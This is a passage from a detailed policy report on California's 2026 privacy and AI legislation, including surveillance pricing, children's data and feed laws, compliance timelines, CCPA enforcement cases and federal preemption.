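With 30 new parents, personalised pricing makes each of them pay $20 more and lowers nobody's price. With 50, the shop would otherwise have charged everyone $50, so personalised pricing lets the other half buy a thermometer they would have gone without. Retailers can therefore be right that the practice lowers some people's prices, depending on what the shop would have charged without the data. Real software also makes mistakes and may charge $50 to a grandparent who would have paid only $30.

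### What AB 2564 would have banned

The final version, from August 21, would have prohibited retailers from using data analytics, AI or similar technology to set a customised price based on personal information. It also prohibited random price differences between people using a website or app. CalMatters' *AB 2564* (2026) reproduces the text, under which the thermometer shop's options would have been:

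| What the shop does | Result under AB 2564 |
|---|---|
| Charges $50 to people whose browsing suggests they are new parents | Prohibited |
| Shows shoppers random prices to see who still buys | Prohibited |
| Charges more solely because delivery to an address costs more | Allowed |
| Gives all teachers 10% off on terms it publishes | Allowed |
| Gives $5 off to everyone who left the thermometer in an online basket | Allowed |
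| Gives that $5 only to those whose other data suggests they would not pay full price | Prohibited |

The bill had similar exceptions for first-time visitors, returning members and people who had bought related goods. In each case, the shop could use that one fact but could not combine it with other personal information. It also had to offer the same discount to everyone the fact applied to. Separately, the shop could give loyalty programme members discounts on equal, disclosed terms.

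AB 2564 covered only goods, so an airline or hotel could have kept setting prices based on browsing history. It also exempted licensed car dealers that followed a state rule on advertising the total price. An earlier version let public prosecutors seek civil penalties and consumers seek court orders. The August version included neither provision, so enforcement would probably have depended on general consumer protection laws.

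### How common the practice is

There is good evidence that online prices vary between shoppers, but much less that sellers set them from personal profiles. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak et al., 2014) found that nine of 16 shopping and travel sites varied either prices or the order of results between users. That study is old, and reordering results is not the same as charging someone more.

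In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission published early findings from a study of companies that sell pricing tools. The companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing shops. The findings showed that the tools could use details such as location and browsing behaviour, but did not show how many clients charged individuals different prices. The commission dropped the study soon after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*.

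Later that year, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, had 437 volunteers check grocery prices on the delivery app Instacart. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from random tests that did not use personal data, and it ended the tests that December. If Instacart's account is right, the volunteers found the kind of random variation that AB 2564 also banned, not prices based on their personal data.

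In a poll distributed by a grocery workers' union that opposes surveillance pricing, 68% of Americans worried that the practice was raising grocery costs. Opinion polls measure only what people believe, so they cannot settle whether surveillance pricing raises costs.

### Why AB 2564 never reached the governor

AB 2564 passed both houses but did not become law. The Assembly approved it 42–21 in May and the Senate approved an amended version 22–14 on August 31, according to LegiScan's *Surveillance pricing* (2026). The Assembly had until midnight to accept the amendments but did not vote in time.

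This explains the conflicting reports. KALW, a San Francisco radio station, reported on September 1 that the bill had passed, in *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026). According to Gizmodo, the station later reported the missed deadline. The legislature's record still lists the bill as waiting for the Assembly's vote.

The bill may have lacked support as well as time, since it had only one vote more than it needed in the Assembly in May. The California Retailers Association called it "overly broad" and warned that it would endanger discounts and rewards programmes. Senator Catherine Blakespear answered that shops had offered sales and coupons for most of modern history without surveillance pricing. The bill's long list of exceptions supports her argument, though its ban on combining data would have ended some discounts that shoppers like.

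The association said it would support a law against using personal information "to unfairly charge a consumer more", but such a charge is hard to tell apart from a discount. A shop that wants new parents to pay $50 and everyone else to pay $30 can set a list price of $50 and give everyone else $20 off. AB 2564 was written to cover both direct price increases and discounts of this kind. Its supporters will have to introduce a new bill in the session that starts on December 7.

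In April 2026, Maryland became the first state to ban surveillance pricing, but the ban covers only grocery stores, and activists complained of large loopholes. California shoppers still have the CCPA's general rights. From January, they can also use SB 923 to make a shop delete data it bought about them, including data it uses for pricing.

### AB 1018

AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have put broader rules on automated decisions into statute. It would have required developers to evaluate systems used for important decisions, and given people notice and a way to appeal. The Assembly passed it in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that September and carried over into 2026. No official record confirms its final status, but Venable did not list it among the privacy and AI bills on their way to the governor after the session ended. If it did not pass by August 31, it died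 with the session, and CalPrivacy's narrower regulations remain the state's main general rules on these decisions.

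## AB 2246 and AB 1709: children's data and automated feeds

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on how online services treat children. AB 2246 limits what data services can collect about users under 18 and how they can use it. It replaces a 2022 law that federal courts had partly blocked. AB 1709 bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 personalised feeds and other features it classes as addictive. Google, Meta and TikTok have sued to stop AB 1709 before it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

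### The 2022 children's design code

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote both AB 2246 and the law it replaces, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The legislature passed the earlier law unanimously in 2022, drawing on a similar United Kingdom law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026).

Its central requirement was the Data Protection Impact Assessment, a report on how a new online service might harm children. A company had to complete the report before launch and give it to the Attorney General within five days of a request. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) lists the questions the report had to answer. Some were about technology, such as whether the service's algorithms or targeted advertising could harm children or whether it used autoplay to keep them online, and others were about content, including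 whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". If the company found risks, it also needed a timed plan to reduce them before children used the service.

The law also restricted profiling, dark patterns and the reuse of children's data. A company could depart from several of these rules if it had a "compelling reason" to believe that doing so was in children's best interests.

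### How NetChoice challenged it

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued in 2022, before the law took effect. It argued mainly that the law violated the First Amendment. A federal district judge blocked the whole law in 2023, and California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the impact assessments were probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to give the state their opinion on whether lawful content might harm children, and then to reduce children's exposure to it. The court suggested that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. CalPrivacy's risk assessments are therefore more likely to be constitutional, since they concern privacy rather than what people read or watch.

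The Ninth Circuit sent most of the other questions back to the district judge, who blocked the entire law a second time. In March 2026 the appeals court reversed much of that decision. Judge Milan Smith's opinion, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), explains that NetChoice had brought a "facial" challenge, which attacks a law as a whole and not only its effect on a particular company. To win, NetChoice had to show what the law covered and that a substantial share of its applications were unconstitutional. It had not shown this for the law as a whole or for the rule on estimating users' ages. But the court left the limits on data use and dark patterns blocked because they did not make clear what companies were forbidden to do.

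Attorney General Rob Bonta called the ruling a "critical win", while NetChoice vowed to strike down "California's Speech Code permanently", according to MediaPost's *Court Issues Mixed Ruling On California Kids Safety Code*. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, notes that several of the most consequential provisions remained blocked. California therefore could not enforce the main limits its children's privacy law placed on using children's data.

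### What AB 2246 changes

AB 2246 repeals the 2022 law and writes a narrower version in its place. The Assembly gave it final approval 73–1, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The text that CalMatters reproduces makes these main changes:

| Subject | 2022 law | AB 2246 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Required before launch | None |
| Default privacy settings | High privacy, unless the company had a compelling reason | High privacy |
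| Harm to children | No use of data that is "materially detrimental" to a child | Reasonable steps to prevent four kinds of harm |
| Who can sue | The Attorney General | The Attorney General and other public prosecutors |
| Maximum penalty per affected child | $2,500 if negligent, $7,500 if intentional | $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| Time to fix a violation | 90 days | None |

The new law covers businesses, as the CCPA defines them, whose online services children are likely to use. A service qualifies if it is aimed at young children, carries advertising for children, or has features that appeal to them, such as cartoons or games. It also qualifies if company research or other reliable evidence shows that many under-18s use it, or if it closely resembles a service that they routinely use. The law would probably cover a general chatbot that teenagers use for homework, and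 it could cover a similar new chatbot from the day it launches.

AB 2246 does not apply to broadband and phone services or to the "delivery or use of a physical product". The maker of a talking AI toy could argue that this exempts the toy, though the argument would be weaker for an accompanying app.

### The duty to prevent harm

A covered business must take reasonable steps to prevent:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
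- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy rights;
- illegal discrimination.

The business does not have to monitor or remove other people's posts, restrict lawful speech, or rank content in a particular way. This limit responds to the ruling on impact assessments. A game might have to make it harder for strangers to contact children or for children to run up large bills, but AB 2246 would not require a social network to hide posts about dieting.

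The limit protects chatbot companies less, because a chatbot's answers are not obviously someone else's content. If a chatbot encouraged a child to hurt herself, a prosecutor could argue that the company should have taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The company could reply that the answer was lawful speech.

The phrase "a reasonable child" could leave out unusually vulnerable children, such as a girl with an eating disorder, even though they may be most at risk. NetChoice could also argue that the phrase is as vague as the wording the court blocked. That argument is harder to make because "reasonable" is a familiar legal standard, but it is unclear how the standard would apply to the emotions of both a six-year-old and a 17-year-old.

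### Limits on children's data and AI training

AB 2246 prohibits a business from collecting, selling, sharing or keeping a child's personal information unless it needs the information to provide a service that the child is "actively and knowingly engaged" with. The bill makes exceptions for legal duties and certain requests from the authorities, but not for consent. This makes it stricter than the CCPA, which lets a business sell a 15-year-old's data if she agrees.

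Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as her interests or health. Under AB 2246, a business may profile children by default only if it has appropriate safeguards and the profiling is necessary for the service or for the child's safety, privacy or education. Profiling a child to choose her advertisements would rarely meet that test. The bill also restricts collecting a child's precise location and requires an obvious sign while the collection lasts.

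The bill restricts the reuse of data but does not mention AI training. If a user is a child, a business may not use personal information "for any reason other than a reason for which" it collected the information. An exception allows processing needed for safety and security, and "for measurement, auditing, and system improvement".

A chatbot company could describe training as system improvement, but the exception applies only to the rule on reuse, not to the separate rule against collecting or keeping unnecessary data. A company may keep a child's chats if it needs them to show her her chat history, and could then argue that it may also train on them. It would have a much weaker case for keeping them after she closed her account.

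| What a company does with a 15-year-old's chats | Result under AB 2246 |
|---|---|
| Uses them to answer her | Allowed |
| Uses them to test whether its safety filter works | Allowed |
| Trains the next version of the same chatbot on chats it still needs for her account | Unclear, but "system improvement" may cover it |
| Keeps them after she leaves, only to train on them | Probably prohibited |
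| Trains a separate model that predicts what teenagers will buy | Probably prohibited |
| Sells them to another AI developer | Prohibited |

The April version had no exception for system improvement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. That version would have limited training much more clearly, unless the company had named training as a purpose when it collected the chats.

### Contracts and enforcement

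A child can void any part of a contract, including terms of service, that she or her parent entered into "as a result of a design feature" of a covered service. California law already lets minors cancel many of their own contracts, so the most significant addition is that a child can also void terms a parent accepted.

The wording leaves open whether any design feature used in accepting a contract is enough to let a child void it. Almost everyone accepts terms of service by pressing a button, which is a design feature, so on a broad reading a child could void nearly any online contract. A company would argue that the feature must have caused the child to agree, as when an app offers a countdown and a prize for signing up at once. On either reading, a teenager might use the provision to escape a clause requiring private arbitration and then sue in court. She would need to sue under another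 law, because AB 2246 gives individuals no right to sue over violations.

Public prosecutors can seek penalties for each affected child, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million.

Children Now, an advocacy group, sponsored the bill, and supporters included the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Los Angeles Unified School District. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it.

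### What makes a feed addictive

AB 1709, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, uses the same definition of an addictive feed as SB 976, a 2024 California law. The definition covers a feed that selects or ranks other people's posts at least partly by using data about the viewer or their device, whether or not the viewer supplied that data. A feed that uses data this way counts as addictive even if no one has shown that it causes compulsive use.

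*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) describes how social media feeds work, based on companies' accounts in a lawsuit over SB 976. First, the platform removes posts that break its rules, such as those containing nudity. Software then predicts how a user will respond to each remaining post. Meta's models use her past activity and other information about her to estimate the probability that she will like the post, comment on it or watch it to the end. The system then ranks the posts by a score that combines these predictions.

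Suppose a platform gives a like one point, watching to the end two points and a comment four. The predictions for a 14-year-old might be:

| Video | Chance of a like | Chance she finishes it | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate's concert | 60% | 40% | 20% | 2.20 |
| Skateboarding tricks | 30% | 80% | 5% | 2.10 |
| Local news | 5% | 20% | 1% | 0.49 |

The concert video ranks first, with 0.6 points for the chance that she likes it, 0.8 for the chance that she finishes it and 0.8 for the chance that she comments. If she then watches several skateboarding videos, the predictions for similar videos will rise and she will see more of them. The same three videos could rank in the opposite order for another user.

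The definition has exceptions for feeds that rely on what a user asked for. It would probably apply as follows:

| What the platform shows her | Addictive feed? |
|---|---|
| Videos chosen from her viewing history | Yes |
| The most popular videos in the state, in the same order for everyone | No |
| Posts from accounts she chose to follow, newest first | No |
| Results based only on the words she searched for | No |
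| Videos popular near her, using a location the platform has stored | Probably |
| The next part of a creator's series, if she has to press play | No |

### The rule for users under 16

Lecher (2026), in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, explains that AB 1709 treats infinite scroll and autoplay, as well as recommendations, as addictive features. A platform that shows a 14-year-old the newest posts first, instead of recommended ones, would therefore still have to turn off infinite scroll.

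The June version of AB 1709 would have barred children under 16 from holding accounts on platforms with addictive feeds, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026). The final law instead lets them have accounts without the addictive features. A platform that does not offer such accounts must delete its under-16 users' accounts and the associated personal information, as The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) reports.

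SB 976 continues to apply to older teenagers. It protects everyone under 18 but lets parents consent to a personalised feed. It also requires platforms to let parents limit a child's time on such a feed, with one hour a day as the default.

AB 1709 also creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission. Under the June version, the commission's duties would include advising the Attorney General on implementing and enforcing the law.

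### Checking age without collecting more data

A platform cannot treat users under 16 differently unless it knows which users those are, so it has to check adults' ages too. AB 1709 sets requirements for age assurance, which means establishing or estimating someone's age. From January, SB 976 will also require platforms to follow the Attorney General's regulations on identifying minors.

The most reliable ways to check a user's age collect the most sensitive data. An identity document shows a date of birth, a name, a photograph and often an address. Software can estimate age from an image of a face, but it cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, so borderline users may have to provide a document as well. A platform can also guess age from what people watch and whom they talk to, but this requires the kind of profiling that the age check is meant to protect children from. These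 records are attractive to thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age appeals.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act provides a way to check age with less data. An app developer must request a signal from the phone's operating system or app store that gives the user's age range without an identity document. Once the developer receives the signal, the law treats the developer as knowing that range, even if the developer ignores the signal. The signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered on the device.

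AB 2246 requires businesses to estimate age through this system unless they give every user the protections meant for children. It also bans them from keeping age-check data for another purpose or for longer than the check requires. AB 1709 has an equivalent option, but social networks are unlikely to use it because they would have to remove personalised feeds for adults.

Courts have not settled whether age checks are generally constitutional. In the NetChoice case, the Ninth Circuit found too little evidence to block the 2022 law's age-estimation rule. EPIC's *Amicus Briefs* similarly argues that a court could not judge SB 976's age checks until the Attorney General had decided which methods were reasonable.

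### Companion chatbots under SB 1119

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, amends California's law on companion chatbots, and Newsom signed it the same day. It requires operators to verify users' ages, assess and document the risks to children, and submit to independent child safety audits. It also sets default limits on how long a child can chat, according to Tobey and colleagues. Operators will need to record children's use to apply those limits. WilmerHale notes that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. If the operator is a business under the CCPA, AB 2246 also applies, so the operator cannot by default mine a teenager's conversations for advertising or sell them for that purpose.

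### Free speech and the case for AB 1709

Critics of the new children's laws worry that they will cut young people off from lawful speech. ACLU California Action, LGBT groups and technology trade associations opposed an earlier version of AB 1709, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1709*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the measure was so broad that it amounted to a social media ban for teenagers. NetChoice raised a related concern about the 2022 law in its *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which cites a coalition's warning that a similar federal bill would pressure services to "over-moderate" what children can see.

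EPIC did not want a ban either. It worked with lawmakers to preserve young people's access, and EPIC (2026) praised the final bill for regulating platforms' design instead. Children's access will depend on whether platforms build versions without the features. SB 976 makes such versions more likely because it already requires feeds without personalisation for minors whose parents have not consented.

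Supporters argue that families cannot solve the problem themselves. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that companies' own documents showed they had designed products to hook children, and that "Parents cannot out-parent an algorithm". When the legislature passed SB 976, it cited estimates that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and more than a third use it constantly. Heavy use does not prove that feeds cause harm, and it also means that these laws affect a lot of speech.

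### The lawsuits against AB 1709

Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits on November 4, 2026. Google and Meta sued in federal court in northern California, and TikTok sued in federal court in the Los Angeles area. All three rely on the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post.

Meta argues that AB 1709 makes the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech", according to Lecher. Google emphasises parents' right to choose, and TikTok argues it would have to redesign its service for younger users. EPIC replies in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that a court already rejected most of these arguments in August.

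Davila ruled this way on SB 976, in a case brought by the same three companies. They argued that their feeds expressed a message, roughly that a user would find these posts interesting. Davila disagreed, writing that the feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests and that a platform does not show someone cat videos because its managers think cats are good. But a rule against hate speech does express the company's own values, and SB 976 left platforms free to enforce such rules.

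The companies had replied that their engineers choose what the algorithm optimizes for. This is partly right, because valuing comments over completed views changes what people see. But, as Davila argued, that choice does not commit the company to any particular viewpoint or subject.

The August ruling does not settle the new cases because it was preliminary, did not decide the Section 230 claim, and does not bind the judge in TikTok's case. In an earlier appeal over SB 976, the Ninth Circuit treated whether a feed expresses the platform's own message as a matter of degree, with some feeds doing so and others reflecting users' preferences. The three companies may therefore get different rulings.

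AB 1709 also goes further than SB 976. Davila rejected the argument about users' right to receive information partly because minors could still search for anything on the platform. If a platform deletes a 15-year-old's account, she may lose that ability and her means of posting. California can answer that AB 1709 allows her to have an account and that the platform chose not to offer one. The state's position will be stronger if at least some platforms offer such accounts.

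## What businesses must do, by when, and who enforces it

Eight of the ten main privacy laws from the 2026 session take effect on January 1, 2027. Businesses must also comply with CalPrivacy's regulations on automated decisions starting that day. SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, and SB 354 a year later.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Start | Enforcer | Penalty | Can individuals sue? |
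|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 923 | CCPA businesses | Delete purchased data on request | January 1, 2027 | CalPrivacy, Attorney General | Up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional | No |
| CalPrivacy's ADMT regulations | CCPA businesses | Explain major automated decisions and offer an opt-out or appeal | January 1, 2027 | CalPrivacy, Attorney General | Same as SB 923 | No |
| AB 883 | Data brokers | Process DROP requests every 30 days | January 1, 2027 | CalPrivacy; public lawyers for officials and judges from July 1, 2027 | $200 per request per day | No |
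| AB 2561 | Makers of apps and operating systems | Keep the privacy settings users choose | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General, some local prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation | Only if they lost money or property |
| SB 690 | Private websites and apps | None; limits who can sue over trackers | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General | $5,000 per violation | Not over pen registers |
| AB 1883 | Employers | No AI that reads emotions or collects neural data | January 1, 2027 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | Up to $500 per violation | Unclear |
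| AB 1331 | Employers | No monitoring in bathrooms | January 1, 2027 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | Up to $500 per violation | Not directly |
| SB 947 | Employers | Human check before automated discipline or dismissal | July 1, 2027 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | $500 per violation | Not directly |
| AB 2246 | CCPA businesses whose services children are likely to use | Limit children's data and prevent serious harm | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General, other public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional | No |
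| AB 1709 | Social media platforms | No addictive features for under-16s | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General | Unconfirmed | No |
| SB 354 | Insurers and agents | Share data only when needed or agreed | July 1, 2028 | Insurance Commissioner | At least $5,000, up to $1 million in total | For some rights |

The CCPA fines started at $2,500 and $7,500. The higher fine also applies when a business knows the consumer is under 16. CalPrivacy adjusts both fines for inflation, next in January 2027.

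WilmerHale finds that SB 1119, on companion chatbots, is the only AI or privacy law from the session that lets the person harmed sue. It is the only one that creates a new right to sue, but people may still be able to sue in some cases under the Private Attorneys General Act and the existing insurance law.

Lawsuits over data breaches, which the CCPA itself allows, could cost a company far more. When poor security lets thieves take certain data, such as email addresses with their passwords, each affected consumer can claim $107 to $799 without proving a loss.

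### An online retailer in 2027 and 2028

Suppose an online-only company sells household goods to adults. It has 200,000 customers and 300 employees in California, and annual revenue of $60 million. It buys marketing data from a broker, runs advertising pixels on its site, uses a vendor's AI chatbot and schedules its warehouse staff with software.

The CCPA covers this retailer because of its revenue. It would probably cover the retailer even with much lower revenue, because it also covers businesses that share data about at least 100,000 Californians a year, and the pixels share visitors' data with advertising networks.

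SB 923 and the three employment laws therefore apply, and so does AB 2561 if the retailer has an app. AB 2246 probably does not, unless the retailer adds something that attracts children, such as a toy shop with cartoon games. AB 883 does not apply either, because the retailer deals directly with its customers. But CalPrivacy's regulations treat a company as a data broker if it sells information it did not collect directly from its customers. If the retailer resold the income estimates it had bought, it would have to register as a data broker and process DROP requests.

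| Date | What the retailer needs | Does its programme for other states cover this? |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | A way to delete purchased data, and a suppression record | Yes, unless it uses the opt-out alternative |
| January 1, 2027 | A web form or portal for privacy requests | Probably not |
| January 1, 2027 | App updates that keep customers' privacy settings | No |
| January 1, 2027 | A notice to staff, if software assigns shifts without a manager's review | No |
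| January 1, 2027 | Workplace tools that do not track staff in bathrooms or use AI to read their emotions | No |
| July 1, 2027 | A human check and a written notice for dismissals based mainly on software | No |
| December 31, 2027 | A risk assessment of its advertising pixels | Partly |
| April 1, 2028 | A summary of its risk assessments for CalPrivacy | No |
| During 2028 | A cybersecurity audit, with the report due by April 1, 2029 | No |

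The retailer may already have done the deletion work to comply with Virginia's law, but the web form is more likely to be new. Sourcepoint notes that Texas requires companies with websites to accept requests on those sites but exempts online-only companies that deal directly with consumers, as California did until SB 923.

The pixels need the most attention because SB 690 leaves lawsuits under § 631 in place. More visitors will also opt out of sharing once browsers offer AB 566's signal in January, and the CCPA already requires the retailer to honour such signals.

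The risk assessment deadline applies if the pixels were running before 2026. Virginia and Colorado already require companies to assess targeted advertising, and CalPrivacy accepts an assessment written for another state if it covers everything California requires. The retailer can therefore start from an existing assessment and add what is missing.

No new deadline applies to the chatbot, but the retailer should check before January whether the vendor can use customers' chats for its own products. If the vendor can, the retailer may be "selling" the chats as the CCPA defines it, and also risks a wiretap claim.

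The legislature also passed AB 1609. According to Venable, it would require large private businesses to disclose that a customer service chatbot is not human if customers could be misled, and to let customers contact a human agent during business hours. The retailer should confirm whether the bill became law and whether its definition of a large business includes a company with 300 employees.

Scheduling is the hardest part to classify. CalPrivacy's regulations treat assigning work as a significant decision, so if software sets the schedule without a manager's review, the retailer must notify staff and explain the output on request. The retailer probably doesn't have to offer an opt-out, because the regulations make an exception for assigning work.

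SB 947's human check and notice apply only if a manager also uses the software to discipline or dismiss someone. The bill text on GovBuddy requires the notice to be in the language the employer normally uses with staff, so a warehouse that gives instructions in Spanish must write it in Spanish. Cities and counties can also give employees stronger protection. The retailer should keep records of these decisions from the start, because it may have to prove that it complied.

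CalPrivacy's regulations also require cybersecurity audits. A business above the revenue threshold needs one if it handles sensitive information about at least 50,000 consumers. Account passwords are sensitive information, so a business with 200,000 customer accounts probably meets that condition. The first audit is due by April 2028 for companies with revenue over $100 million, April 2029 for those with $50 million to $100 million, and April 2030 for those under $50 million.

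### A small app maker

Suppose two founders and one employee make a sleep-tracking app with 40,000 California users. It earns $900,000 a year from subscriptions and carries no advertising. The company meets none of the CCPA's tests, so SB 923 and CalPrivacy's regulations do not apply. AB 2246 does not apply either, because it uses the CCPA's definition of a business.

AB 2561 does apply. If a user has turned off a setting that sends her sleep data to the company for research, an update must not turn it back on without her consent. The founders can check this easily by comparing the settings on a test phone before and after each update.

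From January 1, 2027, the company must also request the age signal that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems and app stores to provide. If the signal shows that a user is under 13, a federal children's privacy law requires a parent's consent before the company collects that user's data. The federal law has no minimum company size.

The three employment laws protect the company's one employee. They add little work unless the founders use software to judge or monitor her.

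SB 690 covers mobile apps, so it helps the company as much as the retailer. But the remaining wiretap claims are more dangerous for a small firm. Ten successful claims at $5,000 each would cost $50,000, before legal fees.

If the company added advertising and shared the personal data of 100,000 Californians a year with advertising networks, it would become a CCPA business regardless of its revenue and would immediately have to set up deletion, opt-outs and the rest of the programme.

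### What compliance costs

Legislative committees estimate a bill's cost to the state, which is a poor guide to what companies will spend. Opponents of SB 947 did not estimate companies' costs either, though the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by WilmerHale, identified one source of legal costs when it complained about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards".

CalPrivacy argues that SB 923 adds no new burdens for businesses that already delete all of a person's non-exempt data in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey. That is reasonable for the deletion itself, but the argument doesn't cover the new web form or companies that operate only in California.

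CalPrivacy's regulations have the best-documented costs. In 2024, the agency estimated that its first draft would cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, including the cost of audits and risk assessments. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $834 million of that. After CalPrivacy narrowed those rules in 2025, it lowered that estimate to $143 million because far fewer businesses would have to comply.

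A 2019 economic assessment prepared for the Attorney General assumed that a firm with 100 to 500 employees would initially spend $450,000 to comply with the CCPA, and a firm with fewer than 20 would spend $50,000. These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of SB 923 because they covered a whole new privacy programme. A retailer that already has one should spend much less, though the audit and the risk assessment are new work.

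### How California has enforced the CCPA

CalPrivacy and the Attorney General have brought few CCPA cases compared with the number of businesses the law covers. The cases have a lot in common, as this selection shows:

| Company | Announced | Enforcer | Amount | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | Attorney General | $1.2 million | Sold data through website trackers without saying so, and ignored browser opt-out signals |
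| Honda | March 2025 | CalPrivacy | $632,500 | Demanded too much information from people opting out |
| Todd Snyder | May 2025 | CalPrivacy | $345,178 | Opt-out tool did not work for 40 days |
| Healthline | July 2025 | Attorney General | $1.55 million | Kept sharing data with advertisers after people opted out |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | CalPrivacy | $1.35 million | Faulty opt-outs, and no proper privacy notice for job applicants |
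| Disney | February 2026 | Attorney General | $2.75 million | Opt-outs did not cover all of a customer's devices and services |

All six cases involved opt-outs, which an investigator can test by visiting a website and watching what data it sends. The retailer is therefore most likely to face enforcement over its pixels. Todd Snyder, a clothing company, had relied on an outside vendor's privacy tool, and CalPrivacy held the company responsible for checking that the tool worked.

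Outsiders have a harder time checking whether a company has deleted purchased data. But a customer can ask a retailer to delete her data, wait, and then ask what it still holds. If the answer includes an income estimate, she has good evidence for a complaint.

In the Honda case, CalPrivacy based $382,500 of the total fine on the company's treatment of 153 people, at the then maximum of $2,500 each. By the same method, a retailer that ignored 500 deletion requests could owe $1.33 million at the current rate. An employer that failed to give ten dismissed employees the notice SB 947 requires would owe $5,000.

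A data breach could cost the retailer more than either. If poor security let thieves take the passwords of all 200,000 customers, a successful class action would cost it at least $21.4 million.

CalPrivacy's $1.55 million fine on Hertz in November 2026 suggests that large cases will continue. The agency's past cases are less helpful for predicting how it will enforce the rules on automated decisions, because businesses do not have to follow those rules until January 2027. They are also no guide to how the Labor Commissioner will enforce SB 947, which calls for a different kind of investigation. Investigators will have to examine how managers made particular decisions, probably after an employee complains.

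### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt (override) state laws. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place, or a ceiling, which overrides them. For example, if Congress gave companies 60 days to delete data, California could keep its 45-day deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to try to limit state AI laws without Congress. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). It does not cancel any state law, so companies must comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

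SB 947 and AB 1883 are the most obvious targets for the task force because they regulate AI and similar software by name. A challenge would be difficult, since both laws concern how employers treat staff, which states have long regulated. The task force has less reason to challenge SB 923 or AB 883, which apply to data whether or not anyone uses AI.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override AI laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The commission's theory remains untested. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but Colorado replaced it in May before any court ruled.

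Bills in Congress could limit state AI laws further. A draft from June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

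The FRONTIER Act would probably leave all ten California privacy laws in place. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill preserves generally applicable laws, protections for minors, and rules for companies that use AI rather than develop it. California's new laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813, seem more likely to be overridden. In November, Trahan called for the bill to go further and set only a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

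The SECURE Data Act is a much greater threat to the CCPA. The Republican bill would replace 22 state privacy laws with one national standard, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), a June report by the news agency IANS. Supporters argued that uniform rules would help small businesses, while critics objected that the bill would weaken stronger laws such as California's. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office opposed the bill because it would prevent states from adopting stronger protections.

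Such a ceiling would most directly affect SB 923 and CalPrivacy's regulations. It could also affect AB 883 and AB 2561, depending on how Congress defined which state laws it replaced. The employment laws would be less likely to be replaced if the national standard covered only people acting as customers, as most state privacy laws do.

A separate federal bill on children's online safety could affect AB 2246 and AB 1709, depending on its final wording. In June, leading House members agreed on changes to the bill, partly to address Democrats' concerns about its effect on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The technology companies' First Amendment lawsuits are a more immediate risk to AB 1709.

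Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will die, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, which makes broad preemption of state laws harder to pass. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that new AI regulation would also have to survive a presidential veto. A company that delays its January work in the hope of preemption is therefore making a poor bet.

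### A new governor

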